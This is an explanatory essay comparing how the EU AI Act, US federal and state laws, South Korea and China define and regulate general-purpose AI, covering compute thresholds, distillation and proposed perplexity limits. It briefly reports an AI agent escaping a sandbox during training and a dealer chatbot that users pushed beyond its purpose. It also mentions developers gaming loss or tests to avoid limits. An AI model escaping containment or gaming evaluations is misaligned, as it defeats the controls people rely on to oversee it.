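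The Council's definition also had problems. It covered any system "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions", such as image recognition or translation, both of which the White House had counted as narrow AI in 2016. Even the test for having no fixed purpose depended on what the provider intended. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, thought the definition might cover methods as simple as linear regression, which fits a straight line through data points. They cite a survey in which 45 percent of European AI start-ups believed their products were general-purpose under the definition and another 13 percent weren't sure.

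OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council's vote. The European Parliament was working more slowly and had time to react. In March 2023 its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed to treat any AI that wrote complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this would make "numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". His objection had merit, because most people who ask a chatbot for a text want something low-risk, such as a letter.

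By June, Parliament had settled on a middle course, proposing separate duties for foundation models in a new article, 28b. Developers of these models would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy and the environment, with help from independent experts, and document any risks they could not remove. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

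Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* attributes the retreat from the March proposal to lobbying. The group, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, counted 277 meetings about AI registered by members of Parliament in 2023, 185 of them with companies or trade associations. In March 2023, Microsoft told the Commission that the law should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", and OpenAI had argued the same shortly before it released ChatGPT. The big developers were in effect defending the Commission's original design, which would have left most of the work to their customers. The meetings are evidence that companies had access, but not that they changed anyone's mind, and Voss's objection was a good enough reason to drop the March proposal.

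The last serious resistance came from governments. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) names France, Germany and Italy among the states that challenged Parliament's approach in the autumn of 2023. In November those three circulated a joint paper arguing that the risks lay in applications of AI rather than in the technology itself. They wanted developers of foundation models to follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first.

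France also had a company to protect in Mistral AI, a Paris start-up founded that May, which had raised €105 million to build a European rival to ChatGPT. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and one of Mistral's founding advisers, wrote that Parliament's rules would in practice prohibit European language models.

Spain, which then held the Council presidency, drafted the compromise. It wrote in *Preparation for the trilogue* (Council of the European Union, 2023), a note to the other governments, that the Council had focused on finished systems and Parliament on the models inside them, although both seemed to have the same concerns. Spain proposed light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. It suggested presuming that a model was among the most capable if training it took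 more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP).

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after 36 hours of talks, according to Gstrein and colleagues. They lowered the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, which covers more models. But the final Act requires only developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them by standard methods, whereas the Spanish draft would have required this of every developer of a general-purpose model.

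### Did ChatGPT break the law?

According to a popular account, ChatGPT took EU legislators by surprise and made the AI Act obsolete before it had passed. Gstrein and colleagues write that the popularity of systems like ChatGPT "surprised" legislators in 2023. Boine and Rolnick write that policymakers recognised the gap in the Act after ChatGPT came out, and they compare the late additions to forcing a square peg into a round hole.

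Uuk replies that the gap was real but that people had noticed it early, and that ChatGPT only made it "politically impossible to ignore". In his view, the institutions were right to revise the text when the technology changed during negotiations. He has a stake in the argument, because he helped to shape the general-purpose provisions and heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups that sent the 2021 warning.

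The dates still support him. Slovenia's draft came a year before ChatGPT, and the Council's position came six days after it, too soon for 27 governments to have negotiated a legal text in response. GPT-3 was already in use when the Commission published its proposal, so the proposal was out of date from the start. That is a more serious criticism of the Commission than the popular story, since nobody could have blamed it for failing to foresee ChatGPT, which launched nineteen months later.

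But Uuk's account makes the early changes sound better than they were. Slovenia's article would have left general-purpose systems outside the Act, and the Council's position postponed the difficult decisions and gave developers an easy way to avoid obligations. The current duties on models come largely from Parliament's text of June 2023, which its members wrote while ChatGPT was in the news every day. Without ChatGPT, the Act would probably have mentioned general-purpose AI but required little of the companies that make it.

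Boine and Rolnick's complaint about the square peg applied best to Parliament's version, which put foundation models in the part of the law on high-risk uses, where they did not belong. The final Act gives models their own chapter, in which intended purpose plays almost no part. The division still causes difficulty in cases like the recruiter's, where a company has to work out whether it has turned somebody else's general product into a high-risk one.

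### What is a "distinct task"?

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Other companies must also be able to build it into a variety of products. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research before release. It doesn't compare models with people, so EU officials don't have to decide whether a model has reached AGI.

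They do have to decide what a distinct task is, which the Act doesn't define. Uuk and his co-authors had compared four possible approaches during the negotiations.

One way to define general-purpose AI was to count the tasks a system could perform from an official list. The American occupational database O*NET has a list of about 19,500 job tasks and a shorter one of about 300 work activities. The longer list treats recommending an economic policy and advising on one as separate tasks. Ranking nurses and ranking engineers might also count as two tasks, so a simple CV screener could appear versatile. Someone would also have to update the list as new kinds of work appeared.

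Counting tasks also ignores how well a system does them. A basic autocomplete program could in principle write an entire report, though a terrible one. Uuk and colleagues therefore considered counting only tasks that a system does well, as measured by standard tests. Officials would then have to choose the tests and the pass marks, and a developer that wanted to avoid the law could make sure its model failed.

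The approach based on adaptability, or how easily a system takes on a new task, best fits the technical difference between GPT-3 and a classifier. A face recognition program works only on faces, while GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. It could do this even inside a product with a single official purpose. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found prompts that let them use the whole model. A regulator who looked only at the game's intended purpose would have missed these other uses.

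The remaining approach relied on emergence, the appearance of new, unplanned abilities in larger models. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might manage a task that a similar one trained with 10²⁰ FLOP could not do at all. But nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear, and a model that has shown none so far might still be general. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues also argued in 2023 that many of these sudden jumps came from how researchers scored the tests.

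Uuk and colleagues suggested that passing an agreed threshold on any of the four should be enough. The Act's definition partly reflects two of them, since a model must do a "wide range" of tasks and do them "competently". But lawmakers didn't specify how many tasks a model must do or how well it must do them.

### The Commission's shortcut

In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), the European Commission concluded that a precise list of tasks was not feasible. It had to give developers something they could check, so it chose a two-part indicator. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission singled out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. GPT-3, trained with about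 3 × 10²³ FLOP, meets both conditions.

Using the common estimate of six operations per parameter for each word fragment, the Commission worked through several real models without naming them. One has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion fragments:

6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

That is three-quarters of the threshold, so the model does not meet the indicator. A model of the same size trained on about 4.4 trillion fragments would have reached it. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent, but adding 30 percent would bring this model to 9.8 × 10²², just below the threshold.

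The table compares it with two of the Commission's other examples and with GPT-3.

| Model | Parameters | Word fragments | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²³? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's Model A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | No |
| Commission's Model C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Commission's Model E | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ | Yes |
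| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | Yes |

Model C has less than a sixth of Model A's parameters but is above the compute threshold because it was trained on eleven times as much text. The Act's preamble, however, suggests that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general-purpose. By that standard Model A qualifies and Model C does not, which is the reverse of the result based on compute. The Commission chose compute because it combines parameters and training data in one number, which it admits is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

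The Commission also chose where to draw the line. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) records that the consultation draft put it at 10²² FLOP. Model A would have been well above that. The Commission explained that universities and nonprofits had trained several of the models used to set the lower figure, and had done so only for research. It decided that these were poor examples of the models the Act was meant for.

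### Large models that stay outside

A model that meets the indicator is expected to be general-purpose, but the facts about a particular model can show otherwise. The Commission gives the example of a model trained to transcribe speech using 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold. It also generates text, so it meets the indicator, but the Commission does not treat it as general-purpose if it can do only "a narrow set of tasks" competently.

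Large models that only make music, sharpen images or read text aloud also fall outside the general-purpose category. So does a sound-effects model that can produce speech, as long as it can't keep a short conversation consistent. Models trained only to play chess or predict the weather don't even meet the indicator, however much compute they used, because they don't generate language, images or video on request.

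Conversely, a model below the compute threshold still counts as general-purpose if it turns out to be general. So when the threshold gives an implausible result, the Commission returns to the older question of whether a system does a few things or many. It still hasn't specified how many tasks are enough. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

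### The two tiers of duties

Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. They must also give companies that build on a model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from most of the documentation requirements, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

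The start-up that rents a model to build a CV screener can now get the information it could not have demanded in 2021. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* points out that a company buying a narrow model for the same purpose still has to secure such information by contract, although a narrow model can be just as biased.

The heavier duties begin at 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the lower threshold and about thirty times the compute used for GPT-3. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold matches the most advanced ones and so carries systemic risk. Its developer has to evaluate it, try to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The compute total includes more than the main training run. If a developer has a model write 100 practice answers and trains on the best ten, it normally has to count the compute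 for all 100.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may contest this presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than the threshold implies. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the upper tier if its abilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it.

Companies that adapt someone else's model mostly stay out of both tiers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they become providers of a general-purpose model only if adapting it takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For GPT-3, that would mean training on about 100 billion more word fragments. A company that fine-tuned it on 10,000 job applications would train on about 10 million. It would have no obligations as a model provider, but if it sold the result for screening applicants,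 it would be the provider of a high-risk system.

### Where "narrow" survives

The Act's operative rules use the word "narrow" to describe tasks, not AI systems. Article 6(3) exempts some systems from the high-risk category even in listed areas such as hiring. One ground for exemption is that the system performs only "a narrow procedural task". The preamble's examples are turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents by category and spotting duplicates among a large number of applications.

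The AI Act exempts some systems from its high-risk category because a system with a small, mechanical part in a decision is unlikely to affect the outcome. A chatbot built on one of the world's largest models could qualify if its provider offers it only for removing duplicate CVs. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, which means evaluating personal traits such as their performance at work or their reliability. This rules out a classifier that scores applicants on how well they would do the job, even though it is clearly narrow AI by the White House's 2016 definition.

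The provider makes this judgement itself and has to document it before selling the system. Some cases will be close. Sorting CVs by the job each person applied for is clerical work, but sorting them by "seniority" may involve judging the applicants. A provider has an incentive to describe both tasks as clerical.

### The repair takes effect first

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise anyone for ignoring them until 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can now demand documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into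 compliance.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Mätzler notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were more complicated than that. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The requests went to more than 30 recipients, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that they followed a series of security incidents at large AI laboratories.

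The Commission's tone hardened in September. After incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A company can withdraw a chatbot from its own servers within minutes, but recalling a model that thousands of people have already downloaded would be much harder, and there are few useful precedents in product law. For ordinary problems, the AI Office still prefers technical discussions with developers.

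The project began with the rules for high-risk uses, but those rules do not yet apply. They were due to apply to hiring and the other listed uses on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law known as the AI Omnibus took effect and moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

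In December 2026, the chatbot's developer already has to answer the AI Office's questions about training data. The letter-writing version has to make clear to users that it is AI, which Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists among the requirements that began in August. A company that sells the same chatbot for ranking job applicants has another year before the Act's high-risk duties apply to it, and one that sells it for diagnosis has twenty months. Regardless of the Act, both companies must already obey data protection law, and the first must also obey discrimination law and the second medical device law.

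## What do other governments use in place of "narrow" and "general"?

Outside the EU, lawmakers mostly regulate AI by properties that are easier to check than generality, such as the amount of computation used to train a model, its developer's revenue, or whether the public can talk to it. The systems covered depend on the property chosen. California has special duties for a few of the largest models in the world, while China's main rules on generative AI apply even to a small image generator if the public can use it.

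### Training compute

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first US rule to use the amount of computation in a model's training to decide which models it covered. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the Commerce Department, including how they protected it from theft and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³.

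No publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ operations at the time. Outside estimates for GPT-4 were about 2 × 10²⁵, so the main threshold was meant for the next generation of models. But ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the main one. ESM3 works only with proteins, so it is narrow by the White House's 2016 definition. The order's drafters evidently thought that a narrow model in a dangerous field needed watching at a much lower level of computation than a general one.

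President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and no federal threshold has replaced it.

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Before release, a developer would have had to assess whether its model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Wang and colleagues single out this requirement for criticism. Developers would also have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down.

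The bill's two conditions, on computation and cost, nearly coincided in 2024. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second takes about 69 million hours to perform 10²⁶. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million. If the rental price halved, the same training would cost $70 million and fall outside the bill, though the model would be just as capable.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the models the bill covered, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He had a point about specialised models, since the bill would not have covered ESM3 or similar models. That gap is a reason to add a lower threshold for biology, as Biden had done, but it doesn't show that the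 largest models need no rules.

### Adding the size of the company

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Generality is still part of the legal test, but legislators did not specify how general a model must be. This will seldom matter in practice, because a company that spends $100 million on a model usually wants it to do many things.

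Every developer of a frontier model must publish a report when it releases a new model and must tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 defined large developers by how much they had spent on computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's law and adopt the same $500 million revenue test. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days.

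The American thresholds treat the same models quite differently:

| Model | Biden's order, 2023 | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV screener, 10¹⁸ operations | No | No | No |
| GPT-3, 3 × 10²³ | No | No | No |
| Protein model, 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| Chess program, 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chatbot's model, 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nobody has trained a chess program on that scale, but the example shows the effect of the word "generality" in SB 53. The protein model is the sort of smaller, specialised model that Newsom warned about, and the law he signed doesn't cover it either.

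### How good a measure is compute?

Compute has a great advantage for regulators because developers have to book the chips, so they know the figure before training begins. Nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists, and by then someone may have stolen or used it. Wang and colleagues, who are generally sceptical of compute thresholds, accept that such thresholds are easy to verify, treat all developers alike and allow officials to step in before a harmful system is built. A high threshold also spares small companies and university laboratories.

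The relationship between compute and ability keeps changing, which is a problem for fixed thresholds. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in the field, points out that better software makes it possible to reach the same capability with less training compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take only 1.25 × 10²⁵ two years later. Their range of 5 to 14 months puts the later figure between about 4 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵. A threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would miss the later model across that whole range.

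Some of the most capable models in the world may now be below California's threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations per training run, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These included models that had advanced the state of the art. However, the law adds later training to the original run, so the legal total could be higher than McCandlish's figure.

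Another problem is that developers can put compute into running a model instead of training it. On 12 September 2024, 17 days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI announced o1-preview, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. ARC Prize, which runs François Chollet's puzzles, considers the timing a coincidence of history, because the case for the bill had rested on the danger of ever larger training runs.

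The thresholds leave out the computation a model uses to answer questions, because it doesn't count as training. A model needs about two operations per parameter to produce one word fragment, so a model the size of GPT-3 needs about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations for a 1,000-fragment answer. If it first writes 100,000 fragments of reasoning, the total is about a hundred times as high. OpenAI's o3 needed 172 times as much computation to raise its score on Chollet's puzzles from 75.7 to 87.5 percent.

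The change also shows up in Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests. Epoch found that the best score on the index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The acceleration began around April 2024 and roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

Distillation is a cheaper way round a threshold. A developer has a strong model, the teacher, write answers and then trains a smaller one on them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published several models that it had made this way from about 800,000 examples. One of them, based on a model with 32 billion parameters from Alibaba, scored 72.6 percent on a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, ahead of OpenAI's o1-mini at 63.6. If the examples averaged 5,000 fragments, one pass through them took

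6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That would cost about $1,100 on the rented chip described above. Including Alibaba's original training, on as many as 18 trillion fragments, the total is about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, still far below the 10²⁶ threshold. The compute used for the teacher model doesn't count toward that total. New York's 2025 bill did cover models distilled from a frontier model, but only if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

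Wang and colleagues add that a computation threshold can cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. A climate model may need enormous amounts of computation but pose no threat, while a bot that spreads false stories can run on very little.

Defenders of a threshold can reply that officials only need it to choose which models to examine more closely, and that they can change it. Starting in 2027, California's technology department must advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions. This reply is reasonable for the climate model, which would easily pass a closer examination, but it doesn't help with a distilled model that officials never examine.

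### Regulating developers instead of models

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that the law apply to companies rather than individual models, with the companies selected by a measure such as annual spending on AI research and development. Such a company trains many models, modifies them constantly and uses some internally without selling them. The public needs to know whether the company is careful, which depends on its security, testing and management, and these are much the same for all its models.

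Under this approach, Anthropic would be covered even if a new Claude model took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. SB 53 partly follows this approach, since its heaviest duties depend on a company's revenue. But it covers only companies that have trained a model above the compute threshold.

Revenue is a worse test than spending. Safe Superintelligence, a company that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the middle of 2025 without selling anything. California would not have counted it as a large developer even if it had trained the most powerful model in the world, although a spending test would have included it. Neither test covers a small group that distils another developer's model for $1,100, or a biology laboratory with a modest budget, so regulating companies works best if the greatest dangers come from the few that can afford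 to build frontier models.

The federal government now also deals with the largest developers as companies, but by agreement. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI, but the commitments concern frontier systems. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan centred on internal controls and independent audits, and concludes that the US will stick to self-regulation. Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, reports that boards of directors must also oversee the work and that the pact creates no legally binding rules.

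The Accord applies to a company because its chief executive signed it, so it needs no threshold or definition of generality, and no company can avoid it by training a slightly smaller model. But the six signatories do not include Microsoft or Amazon, which also train large models, or any Chinese developer. A signatory can also withdraw without breaking any AI law. The six have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). There is little evidence by which to judge the Accord until the auditors start work.

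### Areas of use and types of service

South Korea combines a compute threshold with a list of sensitive uses, much as the EU does. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. AI counts as "high-impact" if it could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights in a listed area, such as hiring, lending, health care or nuclear power. The company behind it must manage the risks, explain the results as far as it can and provide for human oversight. Developers of the most advanced systems also have safety duties if training took at least 10²⁶ operations.

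When the Act took effect, the science ministry said it knew of no system anywhere that met the criteria for the most advanced systems. The law's rules for the largest models therefore applied to nobody at first, and it regulated AI mainly through its list of uses. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Foreign companies with enough revenue or enough Korean users must also appoint a representative in Korea.

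In Korea, a chatbot sold for screening CVs could be high-impact, while the same chatbot sold for writing letters would only have to tell users that it is AI. A recruiter can still use the letter-writing version to rank applicants, so the Korean list has the same weakness that lawmakers in Brussels struggled with.

China regulates by type of service. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. The measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use such technology without offering it to the public. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had registered with the national internet regulator.

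The Chinese test is whether a program is available to the public, regardless of its compute or generality. It covers an app that only draws cartoon cats if anyone can download it, but not the country's most powerful model as long as that model stays in the laboratory. The measures also require content to uphold "core socialist values". This test makes sense for a government whose main concern is what the public reads and sees, but it would be a strange choice for one mainly worried about a model escaping or helping somebody build a weapon.

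Several US states also regulate by type of service, in laws on chatbots that act as friends or partners. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and must remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine. The distinction between narrow and general AI remains clearest in these laws' exemptions. California's law exempts bots used only for customer service or certain other business purposes, and New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, has a similar exemption.

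These exemptions depend on either a bot's use or its abilities. California exempts a customer service bot because of its use, whatever else the underlying model can do. It exempts a video game character only if the character cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexual material, or keep up a conversation about anything except the game. The rule for games is harder to satisfy but gives more protection, because a bot's official purpose is a poor guide to its abilities. In December 2023, visitors to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, got its ChatGPT-based sales assistant to write computer code, and it could probably have held long conversations with a lonely teenager too.

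### The argument for regulating uses

The laws on companion chatbots address one kind of use and its harms. Wang, Barocas, Selbst and Venkatasubramanian think legislators should generally take this approach, and that rules aimed at general-purpose models are usually a mistake. They give four reasons, each based on a difference between these models and task-specific AI, their term for a model trained to predict one defined outcome.

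Other governments begin with what a system is used for. Most task-specific systems help to make decisions about people. A program that screens job applicants and one that screens tenants raise the same questions about bias, privacy and the right to an explanation, so one law can sensibly cover both. A general-purpose model can screen applicants too, but it might also write a children's story with unsuitable content, draft a legal document with invented facts or leave a security hole in software it was asked to fix. These cases share only the model, so a rule for all of them has to rely on the model's technical properties, such as its size or training compute. Wang and colleagues call such rules broad in scope but "shallow in substance", meaning that they apply to every use without addressing the particular risks of each.

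General-purpose models are also harder to test because they have no single task to check. Two auditors with the same data should reach the same result on a CV screener, but a general-purpose model's behaviour depends heavily on how each customer instructs and fine-tunes it. Critics of SB 1047 raised this objection because the bill would have required developers to assess a model's potential for harm before anyone had built a product on it.

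General-purpose AI also involves areas of law that classifiers seldom touched. A model's output can copy a protected work, libel a person or imitate a relative's voice in a fraudulent phone call, and it might help someone make a biological weapon. Copyright lawyers argue from decades of cases about originality and fair use, while people who control weapons materials act before harm is certain. Wang and colleagues doubt that one AI statute can serve such different fields.

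Finally, general-purpose models involve more companies. The developer of a hiring classifier often works directly with the employer, so both can foresee the likely problems. A general-purpose model may pass from its developer to a company that fine-tunes it and then to another that builds a product, perhaps in three countries, which makes it hard to tell whose work caused a fault. There is still a case for holding the original developers responsible, because there are only a few of them and everyone else depends on their models.

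Some legislators have confused the two kinds of AI. A New Mexico bill, HB 60, defined AI broadly enough to include systems that generate content, but it required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. A classifier has a list of such factors, such as years of experience, but a language model has nothing comparable. Wang and colleagues find the reverse problem in an early text of New York's RAISE Act, which defined AI in terms of predictions and decisions although its provisions on stolen models were plainly about generative systems. That example is weaker because the bill's duties applied only to frontier models, however broadly it defined AI.

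They also expect companies to redesign products to fall outside any technical definition. For example, EU rules on genetically modified crops targeted plants altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can produce crops with similar traits and comparable or greater risks. AI companies could similarly use distillation to avoid a compute threshold.

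The main reply is that some dangers arise before anyone has chosen a use. A thief can copy a model from the developer's servers the day its training ends. An AI agent can also cause trouble during training. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. No customer or product was involved, so a law about hiring, lending or companion chatbots would not have applied.

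Wang and colleagues accept technical thresholds as a last resort if rules about uses are impractical, if the risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and if the benefits outweigh the harms. The theft of a dangerous model plausibly meets all three conditions. Biased hiring fails the first, since a regulator can test the hiring system and apply discrimination law. So the disagreement is largely about how many risks are like theft and how many are like biased hiring. For risks like theft, a shallow rule may be enough, because a developer can secure a model without knowing how it will be used.

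### Limits on ability itself

Lawmakers care about what a model can do, but that is hard to measure, so they use compute instead. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed measuring capability more directly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should adopt perplexity as a common measure of progress and use it to inform shared safety standards. He wanted laboratories to promise not to cross agreed limits until they understood their models' behaviour well enough and had better tools for monitoring them.

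Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, extended the idea on 30 November. Constantin reports that they proposed limits on how far superintelligence, as the industry uses the word, may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ".

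Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen. Testers take the penalty used in training, −log *p* for a word fragment that the model predicted with probability *p*, and average it over a long passage to get the loss, *L*. Perplexity is then

perplexity = *e*ᴸ

if the logarithms are natural ones. A model that always hesitates between two equally likely fragments, one of them correct, has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

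*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, on OpenAI's published figures, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and the latest models score below 0.8. Since perplexity can't be less than 1, these must be values of *L*, also called log-perplexity. With natural logarithms, they correspond to the uncertainty of choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments for GPT-3.5 and about 2.2 for the newest models. While the score fell by this seemingly small amount, OpenAI's models went from fluent conversation to expert-level work in cybersecurity and new results on open mathematical problems.

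In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures for METR. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If laboratories had agreed in 2025 on a limit that seemed comfortably far away, OpenAI might have reached it within months.

Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute as a basis for limits. Better software lowers a model's perplexity even if the compute stays the same, so a laboratory could not stay within the limit merely by training more efficiently. Perplexity also gives some indication of a model's breadth, unlike compute. A chess program trained with 10²⁶ operations would be very bad at predicting ordinary prose. But how much breadth a model needs to do well depends on the test text. OpenAI used a fixed set of its own computer code,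 and a model trained only on code might do very well on that.

The measure also covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, which rewards the model for solving problems, writing working code and giving helpful answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Anyone who had used both models would have noticed a very large difference. He also warns that laboratories split text into fragments in different ways, which makes their scores hard to compare.

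In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed Pachocki's proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures in return. But he had three objections to using loss as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out these objections with his numbers.

Loss doesn't measure the capability that reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also scored lower, at 137 compared with 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

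Developers could also get round the limit through small changes to the training that make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model.

Finally, Kaplan objected that a limit might make AI more dangerous. If laboratories could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach a model aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic trains models on thousands of reinforcement learning environments, or practice tasks, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

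Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Ivanov measured how fast models whose parameters anyone can download improved over time at the same perplexity. Their scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index still rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open models, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent. The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which he considers far from certain, a perplexity limit could at best cut the speed of progress by about half. The effect would probably be smaller, because companies would work harder on everything the limit didn't cover.

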